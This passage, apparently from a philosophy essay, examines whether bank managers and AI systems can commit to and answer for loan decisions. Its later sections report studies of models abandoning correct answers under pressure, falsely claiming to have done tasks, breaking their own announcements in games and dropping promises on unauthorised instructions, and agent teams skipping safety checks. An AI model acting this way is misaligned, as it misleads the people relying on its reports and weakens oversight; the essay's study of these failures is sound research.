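An intention, in Bratman's sense, is a commitment to a plan that a person keeps to unless there is good enough reason to reconsider. This commitment may concern nobody else. A manager could decide on Monday to approve a loan and change their mind on Tuesday, before telling anyone, without wronging anybody.

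A commitment in Hieronymi's sense is an answer that settles a question. A manager who concludes that the bakery will repay is committed to that answer being right, and if challenged, must give reasons that bear on whether it will repay. The manager can't defend the answer by saying that changing course now would be a nuisance, although that can be a good reason to keep to a plan.

Robert Brandom places undertakings, which are commitments that other people may hold a person to, at the centre of language. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises his account: speakers play a game of giving and asking for reasons, and keep score of what each is committed to and entitled to say. If the loan officer asserts that the bakery took £400,000 last year, the officer takes on a duty to defend the figure if challenged. The manager may repeat it to the committee and refer any challenge back to the officer.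 Brandom's account therefore describes fairly well how a hierarchy can use one person's work without everyone redoing it.

Margaret Gilbert's best-known example of a joint commitment is two people walking together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other has standing to object, because neither could cancel the commitment alone. An officer and a manager who agree to defend the bakery's loan before the committee have the same sort of claim on each other. Ferreira found this link missing between a manager and a machine.

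Finally, an organisation commits itself when someone with that authority signs. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, defines authority as permission to commit and points out that executives can authorise a commitment without producing or adequately examining the analysis behind it.

| Commitment | At the bank | What it takes to drop it |
|---|---|---|
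| Intention | The manager decides to lend and plans the next steps | Enough reason to reopen the plan |
| Answer to a question | The manager concludes that the bakery will repay | Reasons to doubt that it will |
| Undertaking | The manager promises the baker a decision by Friday | A release from the baker |
| Formal authorisation | The manager signs the loan agreement | Whatever the contract and the bank's rules allow |

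Belief, intention and commitment can each occur without the others. A bank manager may believe a bakery will repay a loan but not yet have decided to lend. A manager who promises a decision by Friday without intending to keep the promise has still made it. And a manager who signs forty loan agreements without reading them has committed the bank to all forty without reaching a view on any of them.

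Hill examines how an organisation can authorise a decision that nobody in it has judged to be sound, even when everyone is careful. Suppose the officer notes that the bakery can repay provided a café chain renews its order in March. An AI system summarises the file accurately, the manager shortens the summary for the committee, and by the time it arrives the condition has become "strong wholesale demand". Hill calls this "qualification attrition". Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the committee has authorised a loan whose repayment depends on a condition it never saw. If the café chain doesn't renew, the officer can defend the original assessment and the committee can defend trusting its staff, but nobody ever judged that the bakery would repay without the order.

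### The argument from commitment

The argument can be put in three steps:

1. To hold someone to account for a decision is to ask them to defend what they committed themselves to in making it.
2. A party that committed itself to nothing has nothing to defend.
3. So a party that cannot commit itself to anything can pass on a decision, but cannot account for it.

The bank's press officer illustrates the appeal of tying accountability to commitment. A good press officer can explain exactly why the bank refused the baker and answer follow-up questions accurately. If the reasons turn out to be bad, however, the committee will not discipline the press officer, who was reporting a decision rather than defending their own. So someone can explain a decision very well without having to answer for it. The press officer did commit to the accuracy of the report, and would have to answer for a mistake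 in it. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) quotes a related view, that a puppet of someone else's will is not a legitimate object of accountability.

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, applies similar reasoning to people who work with AI. A company trains a system on its old hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter decides whom to advance from the resulting shortlist. The recruiter can override the system at any time, and the company can say exactly who signed off each decision. Walton calls the lack of such a person the "attributive gap", and thinks that keeping a human in control can close it. But the recruiter never judged whether the system's standard for a high performer was a good one. Walton calls this the "answerability gap". If nobody made the judgement the decision depended on, blaming the recruiter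 comes close to scapegoating.

Walton wants somebody to close the gap by judging what the system is for, what standards its output must meet, whether it has met them, whether to act on it, and what the final decision should be. Walton therefore treats answerability as something people have to do, not merely a position they hold. This strongly supports the idea that a signature is not enough. But Walton's claim is about the recruiter's failure to judge, and Walton says the gap would remain even if the machine could answer for itself. The three-step argument goes further, because its conclusion is about what a party is capable of.

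The argument is valid only if "commit" means the same thing throughout, and it works better with some of the four kinds of commitment than with others. If "commit" means "intend", step 1 is wrong, because the committee is rarely asking whether the manager stuck to a plan. If it means "formally authorise", a manager who signs papers without reading them has made a commitment and can apparently account for the loans. The 2021 paper *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* includes a case that counts against this. A poorly trained official ranks job candidates using software unsuited to the post, and has no idea why it ranks them as it does. The official has the authority to decide, but could not explain or justify the ranking even with perfect honesty.

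Step 1 is most plausible if committing means settling a question or giving an undertaking. Someone who asks "Why did you think the bakery would repay?" wants a defence of an answer, while someone who says "You told us you had checked the lease" is appealing to an undertaking. The difference matters when someone seems to owe an account of something they never decided.

### Forgetting, paying and inheriting

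Suppose the lease on the third shop let the landlord evict the bakery after a year, and the loan officer never noticed. The officer therefore never judged whether the clause was harmless. If accountability required such a judgment, the officer would have nothing to defend, yet the committee would surely want an explanation.

Smith's account covers some of these cases. An officer who never reads leases evidently does not think they matter much, and the committee can challenge that judgement even if the officer never put it into words. The account fits less well if an officer who always reads leases was interrupted by a fire alarm halfway through this one and forgot to finish it. Forgetting went against what this officer thought important. The committee can instead point to an earlier commitment, because the officer signed an application stating that the lease was in order.

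People also forget their reasons. A manager who approved a loan after careful thought three years ago may not remember why. For Smith, the manager is still answerable, since it is enough that there were reasons and that we can reasonably expect the manager to defend them. The manager made a commitment but may be unable to give an account of it, and banks keep files partly for this reason.

The law often makes people pay for things they did not decide. Under vicarious liability, a court may order the bank to compensate the baker if an officer defrauds the baker in the course of the job, even if the bank chose and supervised the officer impeccably. Under strict liability, a baker might have to compensate a customer who broke a tooth on metal in a loaf, however carefully the baker had sieved the flour. Lechterman reports Helen Nissenbaum's similar view that people can be accountable for what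 their subordinates, pets or machines do without being responsible for it.

A defender of the argument can reply that paying compensation is different from giving an account. The court may have no interest in the baker's reasons, and an insurer can pay the bill without defending anything. This reply deals with compensation, but we expect more than payment from people who are strictly liable. In Bovens's chain of command, a minister who knew nothing about a civil servant's mistake still has to explain it to parliament, and "I didn't decide that" is not enough. The customer with the broken tooth may want to hear from the baker as well as the insurer.

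Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote *Anticipatory Human Oversight*, calls this "strict moral answerability": someone can owe an answer regardless of fault. Shoemaker had objected that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the baker had none if the metal was impossible to detect. Kiener replies that the baker had an earlier opportunity, because taking precautions against metal in general is a way of responding to the reasons against hurting customers. The baker can therefore be answerable for this loaf, since guarding against such injuries was part of the job.

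This account is a rival to the argument from commitment because it explains the baker's answerability by a duty and an opportunity, without mentioning commitment. A drawback is that people may owe answers for a great many accidents if taking precautions against a type of harm is enough to make them answerable for it. Baum and colleagues limit this by confining answerability to harms that a person's role required them to guard against, and by keeping it separate from blame. They also reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided, so the baker and the flour mill might each owe the customer a full answer.

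A hierarchy has the most trouble with accountability when an official signs what a predecessor decided. Suppose one manager makes the bakery a binding loan offer in June and retires in July. A new manager, who would have refused, signs the final papers in August. When the loan fails, the new manager can fully defend keeping the bank's word, but that defence does not explain why the bank thought the bakery would repay. If the old manager left no notes, perhaps nobody can explain it. Bovens remarks that people often leave before it becomes obvious that their ideas did not work, so that an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

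This case gives the argument some support, because the new manager does seem to be passing on one decision while accounting for another. But the distinction fades with time. If the bank reviews its loans every year and the new manager renews the bakery's credit without comment, the committee can reasonably treat the renewal as the new manager's own decision, because the manager had a fair chance to reopen the question and chose not to.

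### Commitments that come with a post

A defender of the argument can reply to these cases in two ways. The first reply is that the commitment came earlier. The officer who forgot the lease had vouched for the application, just as a driver who falls asleep at the wheel had chosen to set out tired. The second is that some commitments come with a post. A person who becomes a branch manager undertakes to answer for the branch's loans, including loans made by predecessors and mistakes made by staff. The minister's duty to explain a civil servant's error likewise comes from accepting the office.

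The replies change step 1 so that holding someone to account for a decision means asking them to answer for it because they committed themselves either to that decision or to a role that covers it. The new version is more believable than the original, but it weakens the argument as a defence for the branch manager. Someone who signed the memo without thinking cannot say, "I never settled whether to lend, so I have nothing to answer for." They accepted the job of settling it and must answer for not doing it.

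The idea that commitments come with a post is also open to objection, because not everyone accepts their post. A conscript may not have agreed to anything, but a court martial can still ask why the gate was unguarded. Baum and colleagues hold that duties of this kind attach to a person's position and do not depend on a contract. If so, the court is relying on a duty that conscripts have whether or not they accepted it, and it may be a mistake to call that duty a commitment.

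Accountability may depend on whether a party could make a commitment, even if it has not made one. If an army posted a conscript at one gate and a guard dog at another, and both wandered off, the trainer could correct the dog, but nobody would ask it to justify leaving. They could ask the conscript, who could have taken the duty on as their own and can recognise that other people were relying on it. A party that could not make commitments would be like the dog in this respect, however well it guarded the gate.

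This version keeps the conclusion that a party incapable of commitment cannot account for a decision. But it must be defended against the view that simpler abilities are enough, such as understanding questions, giving reasons and changing course when the reasons are bad. The press officer example gives some reason to doubt this view, since a person can have all these abilities and still only be reporting a decision. A sceptic could answer that the press officer merely lacks the power to change the bank's decision. If the committee handed over that power, along with the duty to use it well, we would naturally say that the press officer now accounts for the bank's decisions. The disagreement is then about whether anyone could have such a duty without being able to commit to it, which the examples do not settle.

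### What the person affected is owed

So far the forum has mostly been the committee, which wants better loans and needs to know whom to trust. A baker or a patient has a different interest in having someone answer to them. Stephen Darwall explains part of this interest in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If someone is standing on your foot, you might point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone who can help a reason to do so. Or you might demand that they get off. The demand gives them a different kind of reason, which depends on your authority to make claims on them and on their accountability to you.

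A demand needs a recipient, and Darwall thinks the recipient must be able to accept it and hold themselves to it. The baker could learn from an independent report that the refusal was a mistake, but the bank would still not have acknowledged that the baker was entitled to complain. This fits the argument from commitment, since accepting a demand means taking on an obligation to do something about it. It does not follow that the person who hears the complaint must have made the decision. The bank could let the baker complain to an officer with real power to reopen the case.

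Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks people are owed more than this in the gravest cases, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, where the decision is made by someone like a judge or doctor who already has duties to the person affected. Susienka thinks somebody should make the decision and communicate it with an understanding of what it will mean for that person's life, and calls this bearing the moral weight.

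Susienka asks us to suppose that the AI system always reaches the conclusion human experts would have reached. If a judge only reads out the system's sentence, the defendant has still lost something, because nobody has looked at the case and taken responsibility for applying that judgement to this person. Susienka calls this a lack of "recognition respect", Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed simply as human moral agents. Having someone to blame for a wrong sentence would not make up for this loss, which occurs even when the sentence is right.

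Susienka also argues that handing over these decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to pass a sentence in person must regularly ask whether the law is a good one. Similarly, a manager at the bank who has told ten bakers in a month that they need a guarantee may go back to the committee and question the rule, whereas a system will go on applying it.

Susienka also makes a weaker supporting argument, that AI systems judge people as members of statistical groups and that probability gives no information about an individual case. But doctors also reason from what happened to earlier patients, and it would be strange to ignore a treatment's success rate because it came from other people. A better argument would be that someone should check whether this patient differs from the others in a way that matters, which a person can do while using the statistics.

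Human decisions also probably don't reliably provide what Susienka values. A judge with sixty cases in a day may sentence people with little thought. Susienka accepts that someone from a group the courts have treated unfairly might reasonably prefer a machine, and that a society might decide the loss was worth accepting. Accuracy also matters. If doctors alone chose the right treatment for 80% of patients and a system did so for 90%, keeping the system out would mean a hundred more wrong treatments for every thousand patients, and few patients would accept that in order to be taken seriously.

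Susienka's account allows a doctor to use the system's advice and then make the decision, provided that the doctor takes up the system's conclusion and endorses it. But Susienka doubts that giving someone the power to override a system will secure this endorsement, because people under pressure will rarely use that power. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's warning that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. The patient would then have a named doctor to complain to, but that doctor might have given the decision little thought.

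The bakery case is different because, although a refused loan can be a serious blow, the baker probably needs an honest reason and a chance to reply more than a manager who feels how serious the decision is. The bank's duty would be closer to a doctor's if the bank were deciding whether to repossess the baker's home.

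## Whether an AI system can make a commitment

If only a party that can commit itself can answer for a decision, it matters whether the bank's AI system is more like the conscript at the gate or the guard dog. The answer may depend on which of the four kinds of commitment is involved, since forming an intention requires less than giving someone your word. It may also differ between a rating model, which only returns a number, and a language-model agent that works on a file for days.

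Intention, in Bratman's sense, is the easiest kind of commitment for software to have. The rating model has no plan to keep to, but an agent that lists the steps for the bakery's application, stores the list and works through it over a week does most of what Bratman requires. On a functional account, which defines an intention by what it does, having one may require nothing more. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how theorists of artificial agents first treated commitment as an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and later as a relation in which one agent owes another an action.

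A system that settles a question has to keep to its answer unless there is reason to doubt it, so it matters what we count as the system. Two officers might give the bakery's file to the same language model in separate conversations and get opposite answers. In that case the model has not settled whether the bakery will repay, although each conversation may contain a settled answer. A bank could deal with this by storing one answer and starting every later conversation from it.

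An undertaking gives somebody else a claim, so the system would have to be something the baker could hold to its word. Philosophers disagree most about this requirement. Formal authorisation requires almost nothing of the software. A vending machine commits its owner to a sale when it takes a coin, and a bank could let a program issue loan offers that bind the bank but not the program.

### Can a chatbot assert or promise?

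A loan officer who says that the bakery took in £400,000 last year has made an assertion and must defend it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making an assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a language model with only its initial training fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second requirement. Their reason, which Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is that losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker, and nothing is bad for a system without interests of its own.

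Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion, that present language models cannot assert, from a premise about what we owe to those we talk with. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, which is a kind of respect, and we ought to respect them in return. Almotahari holds that we owe language models no such respect, so they are not cooperative speakers. Anyone who already thought that a model cared about getting things right would reject the premise that we owe it no such respect.

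Others describe chatbots as doing something short of asserting. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the output means something only within the fiction, though people can still learn from it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne call chatbots "proto-assertors". Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that philosophers disagree about chatbots partly because they disagree about what asserting requires, and that machine outputs fit some conceptions of assertion better than others. That may well be right, but the baker needs a speaker who has to defend what it says, and the chatbot fits that conception badly.

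Liberman (2020) argues that publicly expressing a resolve commits you to acting on it, whether or not you have the resolve. This explains why a manager who says they will decide by Friday must do so even if they never meant to. But a parrot that has learned to say "I'll ring you on Friday" does not owe anyone a call, so it is less clear that the theory covers an AI system, which may never have resolved to do anything.

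A common solution is to treat the chatbot as a spokesperson for the people behind it. Löhr thinks this doesn't cover every case, and imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six, and comes home to cold food. Amazon had warned buyers that the device would make mistakes while it learned, and its technicians find no fault, so Löhr argues that Amazon is not responsible. We must then either widen our idea of responsibility to include the chatbot or deny that it said anything. Löhr prefers the first option, and thinks the second would leave us with no words for what the chatbot does.

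The gap looks smaller than that. Amazon chose to sell a learning device that controls ovens, and a warning in the manual does not obviously cancel Amazon's obligations to the owner. People say that a satnav "told" them to turn left without thinking that the satnav owes them anything. Calling the chatbot responsible does little for the owner unless the chatbot can do more than apologise for the dinner.

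### Nothing to lose

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that organisations control their staff through sanctions affecting things people can't help caring about, such as rank, income and liberty. A developer can train an AI system to avoid penalties, but the developer, an operator or a hacker can just as easily remove that aversion. Deleting a program that misbehaves may protect people, but Schmitz and Bryson see no more value in saying this holds the program responsible than in saying the same about swatting a fly.

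This is a good argument against relying on punishment to control a machine, but it doesn't show that a party must fear punishment to answer for what it did. A manager who has inherited a fortune and no longer cares about the job still has to explain the bakery's loan. However, such a manager would at least understand that they were being dismissed because of the loan, and probably still has something to lose, such as a reputation.

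A system may also be gone before anyone can hold it to a commitment. Suppose the bank's AI agent tells the baker in March that it will look at the application again in September. In June the supplier withdraws the underlying model, which can then no longer keep the promise. The bank installs another model that had no part in making it. If a hundred copies were running in March, it is also unclear whether the promise bound one or all of them.

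Human organisations have the same problem when people retire, and they solve it by keeping records and attaching duties to posts. The bank could give the new agent the old one's notes and the job of rechecking the application. The promise would then survive, but largely because the bank still existed and had arranged for the new agent to keep it.

### Companies and AI systems

The bank is an artificial thing that makes promises, so being artificial can't disqualify an AI system. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List compares companies with some AI systems, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives. In earlier work on groups, List and Pettit argued that we can fairly hold an agent responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on moral grounds, and controls which option it takes. These conditions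 don't mention a body or feelings. List tentatively concludes that AI systems could come to qualify. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody has accepted liability for them.

The comparison with companies is better evidence that a machine could commit itself than that any machine now does. A company has its own money to pay a fine, a legal identity that survives changes of staff, and directors who may be ashamed of what it did. The bank's agent has none of these. A legislature could give an AI system a legal identity and a compensation fund, though a sceptic would say that the people running the fund would then be the ones answerable for what the system did.

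Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues for AI commitment in terms that researchers could test. On this view, a system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. Such commitment requires only a capacity for "meta-reflection", which is necessary and sufficient for it and is roughly the capacity to keep performing as well as one's resources allow by making appropriate changes in oneself. But being committed to a norm is different from owing something to a person. An amateur astronomer may be committed to keeping accurate records without owing them to anybody.

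### Committing on the system's behalf

A company commits itself through its officers, which suggests that a developer or a bank might commit itself on behalf of a system. Some philosophers already describe chatbots as proxies. Löhr quotes Philip Nickel, who calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, and Green and Michel, who hold the people and companies behind a system ultimately responsible for what it says.

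The law can work this way too. MacCarthy's *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger bad advice about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible.

This gives the passenger someone to hold to the advice, but the chatbot's words committed Air Canada, as an officer's signature would have, and not the chatbot. Tang and colleagues mention a standard result in the theory of commitments, that one agent cannot directly commit another. A chatbot that writes "a colleague will call you back" has not committed any colleague unless it can assign the call to one. Similarly, if a supplier guarantees that its system will recheck the bakery's application in September and the system fails to do so, the supplier has broken its word.

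A bank can take responsibility for all of its system's statements, and the baker may need nothing more. But an owner can take the same responsibility for a vending machine, so this arrangement doesn't make the system a colleague who can make its own commitments.

### Information, discussion and sanction

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) tests AI against a definition of accountability much like Bovens's, with three parts: information, discussion and sanction. Kun thinks today's AI too often fails all three. Kun also lets the forum question a responsible party, such as the developer, instead of the machine, so a bank can pass a part of the test that its system fails.

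| | Rating model | Language-model agent | Bank or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A score and whatever the bank logs | Records and stated reasons, which may be unfaithful | Files, test results and details of training, if the forum can obtain them |
| Discussion | None | It can reply to objections and revise its memo | Staff can defend or change the policy |
| Sanction | Others can modify it or switch it off | The same | Fines, court orders and lost custom |

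Kun's example of success is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened job applicants. The auditors checked, among other things, whether the company correctly tested that no group's selection rate fell below 80% of the highest group's. Pymetrics supplied information and technical help, and had 30 days to fix any problems before the auditors published them. It passed the audit. Kun notes that even here the auditors reached their judgement without debating it with the company. The only sanction was publication, which would have hurt the company but not its algorithm.

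Kun's example of failure is a secret algorithm that Houston's school district used to judge teachers by their pupils' test results. The scores played a part in decisions about dismissals and pay, although neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm produced them. The teachers won in court about ten years after the district introduced the algorithm. An organisation that buys a system without the right to examine it can therefore fail the information part too.

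A language-model agent can give something like an account of its own. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor", whose stated reasons an auditor can examine without assuming that the system is really accountable. They trained versions of three small models on rules about fairness and cheating, replacing the usual rules with norm-breaking ones for some versions. These versions gave more self-interested justifications in moral dilemmas, and the operator's instructions could suppress or produce the same pattern.

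An auditor could therefore learn something about a system's training from its reasons, even if those reasons don't describe how it reached its answer. But if the operator can change the reasons with a new instruction, the committee also needs to question the operator. A current language-model agent partly passes the information and discussion parts of Kun's test but fails the sanction part. A rating model does worse, because nobody can discuss anything with it.

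### A gap that somebody designed

Schmitz and Bryson think that asking whether the machine is accountable can do harm. They call it an "ethics sink" when responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent. If the bank writes to the baker that "the system has declined your application", and staff come to believe the system made the decision, nobody at the bank may feel obliged to defend it. Schmitz and Bryson attribute this to design, since the organisation could have bought a system that keeps proper records and could have named a person to answer for its use.

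They compare AI to the procedures and record-keeping of a bureaucracy, its "muscles, sinews, and ligaments". These change what officials can do, but nobody holds a procedure or a record responsible. Their framework requires an organisation to keep clear and just human lines of accountability, to ensure its staff can verify that the system works, and to avoid using AI where this would weaken its legitimacy or its long-term stewardship.

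A supporter of AI commitment might propose a system that nobody could reset, so that penalties would affect it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that such a system would be a poor component for a government. Civil servants have different consciences, and some will question or report a bad instruction. A single system used throughout a ministry would not provide that variety.

They are more convincing about who should answer for a decision than about how easily people can check a system's output. Their example is a system that marks the disputed points in two documents, and an official can verify those points by reading the documents. A manager can't verify the bakery's 10% chance of defaulting that way. They also claim more than they need to when they say that nobody can ever rationally treat a digital system as a moral agent. A bank can require a named manager to answer for every loan without deciding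 whether some future system could also do so.

### Do models stand by what they write?

An officer who has correctly calculated the bakery's turnover should not change the figure just because the manager looks doubtful. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put mathematical and medical questions to three chatbots, then argued for a wrong answer when the chatbot had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The chatbots changed their answers to agree in 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. The chatbots were models from 2024, so the rates may have changed a good deal since.

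In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models that could see their own earlier answer with models that could not. Seeing the answer made models more confident in it and less willing to change it, but models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. On Hieronymi's account, the fact that an answer is already on the page is the wrong kind of reason to believe it, even though keeping it for that reason looks like the stability of a plan. The fact that someone objected is also the wrong kind of reason to change it.

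Tang and colleagues tested whether models make promises they can't keep. They gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". The models had no tools and would not run again until the user wrote. Four small open models failed in 45.9% of replies, either promising something they couldn't do or claiming to have done it already. The researchers' comparison with human labels suggests that the true rate was at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, although it also judged its own replies. Telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failure rate to 25%.

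When the researchers added a scheduler, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%, so whether a system can keep a commitment depends partly on what its operator has connected it to. A loan officer without a diary would also miss appointments, but would probably know not to make them.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests six models in 1,440 episodes set in a team's chat channel. In each, an assistant promises one person that it will do something later, such as book a room once an agenda is final, and somebody then cancels the request. Only the person who received the promise, or someone with authority from that person or from the operator's policy, may release the assistant from the promise. Without a stated policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs where a colleague without that authority told it to. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, often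 made the opposite mistake. It carried out the task in 69% of runs where the right person had cancelled it, typically after acknowledging the cancellation a few turns earlier.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Keeping a ledger of promises stopped four of the five models tested this way from carrying out cancelled tasks. So records and rules can make a model treat a promise much more as a person would, though a new employee would probably know without being told that a colleague can't cancel a promise made to someone else.

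Models are less reliable when breaking their word might benefit them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six economic games in which each player announces a move and then chooses one in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so a model that departed from one was not breaking its own word.

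*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, removed this problem by having three models make their own announcements over ten rounds of each game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least, but broke 61.9% of them in one where somebody had to make a sacrifice for everyone. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% in a game about whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it is half empty. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had usually already described the switch in their private plans.

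Players in these games were told that announcements were not binding, and bluffing is an ordinary part of many games. Some broken announcements were harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama's players announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off. Still, the manager could hardly plan around an agent's announcements if their reliability depended so heavily on the situation. *From Apology to Action* (2026) includes a similar case from another game, where Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated.

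### Giving one agent the job

A system might keep its word about its own task and still leave a serious problem to somebody else. Research on teams of AI agents suggests that this happens often. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) found that teams of agents can behave worse than one agent using the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

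In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The cost limit allows treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between the goals.

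Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, running each about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they used, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 for two less capable models.

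The researchers call the cause diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave an emergency to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix it once they knew. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had done these three things.

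Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having the agents review each other's work. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked much better, though results varied across models. It worked most reliably when the project manager also wrote a document listing the safety requirements. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious rather than making them check more.

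Two other tasks gave weaker support. When the agents built a news recommender, the gap ranged from 3 points for Mythos Preview to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one model. When agents wrote consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above those of a single agent. The study used only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

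The remedy is similar to one a bank might use, since a credit committee also does better to make one manager answerable for a file than to tell everybody to be careful. The safety lead took on more of the work that comes with a responsible post, but did so because of a prompt. The experiment didn't test whether the lead could be held accountable for a patient the program missed.

### Why good behaviour is not enough

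Behaviour is good evidence that a system has intentions or settles questions. If a system kept to its plans and changed its answers only for relevant reasons, even in unfamiliar cases, there would be little reason to deny that it had intentions and settled questions. We judge people in much the same way, so a sceptic who thinks more is required should explain what else is needed.

Promises are harder to establish from behaviour, because they depend on what other people are entitled to demand. Reliability can't be what makes a promise binding, since an unreliable manager is just as bound by a promise as a reliable one. We call the manager unreliable partly because the promises were binding. A cash machine has made no promise to anyone, even though it dispenses the right amount more dependably than most people keep their promises.

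A written apology is weak evidence that an AI system recognises an obligation, because a language model trained on human writing would probably apologise after a mistake whether or not it recognised one. An agent would give stronger evidence by admitting an error that nobody had noticed, or by keeping a promise after its operator had given it a reason to break it. Even then, training might have produced the behaviour without the agent recognising any obligation. But people also learn honesty through their upbringing, so training a system to keep its promises doesn't by itself make those promises empty.

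## Whether a decision-maker can commit to an AI system's output

Even if the bank's AI system can never stand by its rating, the branch manager might be able to. People often stand by work that others have done. A company director, for example, signs the annual accounts without having added up the receipts. But it isn't obvious what a manager commits to by accepting a recommendation to lend, because the recommendation contains several things that a person could accept or reject separately.

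### Four things to accept

A manager commits to the action by deciding to lend to a bakery. They then have to send the offer, release the money and keep to the terms even if the price of flour goes up. They can do all this without understanding the system or the bakery business. But if the credit committee later asks why the bank lent, a manager who has accepted only the action can say little beyond the fact that they decided to.

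A manager has to know the reasons for a loan decision to commit to them. A manager who follows a rating given without reasons is merely conforming. But if the manager reads in a memo that a bakery will have £900 a month left after rent and loan repayments, they can check the figure and defend it as their own reason for lending.

A recommendation also depends on value judgements, such as whose losses matter and how bad a default is compared with refusing a loan to a sound business. The manager can accept these judgements without seeing them, as people accept contracts they haven't read, and the bank may be right to hold the manager to the result. But the manager can't endorse a judgement they have never seen. If the baker asks why the bank ignored the baker's own losses, the manager can only say they didn't know it had.

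Finally, the manager can adopt a policy of following the system on a certain kind of loan unless something looks wrong. To do so, they need to know how often the system has been right about such loans and what would be a reason to stop using it. They do not need to know how it works, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects.

| What the manager accepts | What the manager must know | What the manager can tell the committee |
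|---|---|---|
| The action | What they are signing | "I decided to lend, and I kept the bank's word." |
| The reasons | Which facts favour lending, and why | "The bakery had £900 a month to spare, and I checked the lease." |
| The value judgements | Whose gains and losses count, and how much | "I knew the baker could lose their savings, and I thought the risk was worth taking." |
| A policy of reliance | The system's record, and the loans it covers | "The ratings have been accurate for loans like this, and nothing in the file was unusual." |

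A policy is the easiest of these to defend when nobody understands the system, but it doesn't allow the manager to vouch for every rating. If the system rates 90% of files correctly and the manager follows it on a hundred, they should expect about ten mistakes. They can't sincerely assure the committee that all hundred ratings are correct, though they can say it was reasonable to follow each one. In Hieronymi's terms, the manager has settled whether to rely on the system but may not have settled whether this bakery will repay.

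### A weight nobody showed the manager

Suppose the system estimates that the bakery has a 92% chance of repaying. The bank will make £1,000 if the bakery repays and lose £10,000 if it doesn't. The loan's expected value, meaning the average result over many such loans, is 0.92 × £1,000 − 0.08 × £10,000 = £120. The system approves any loan with a positive expected value, so it approves this one.

A default would also harm the baker, who might lose savings or a good credit record. If we count that harm as £2,000, each default costs £12,000 in total, and the expected value falls to £920 − £960 = −£40. The system should now recommend a refusal, although nothing about the bakery has changed.

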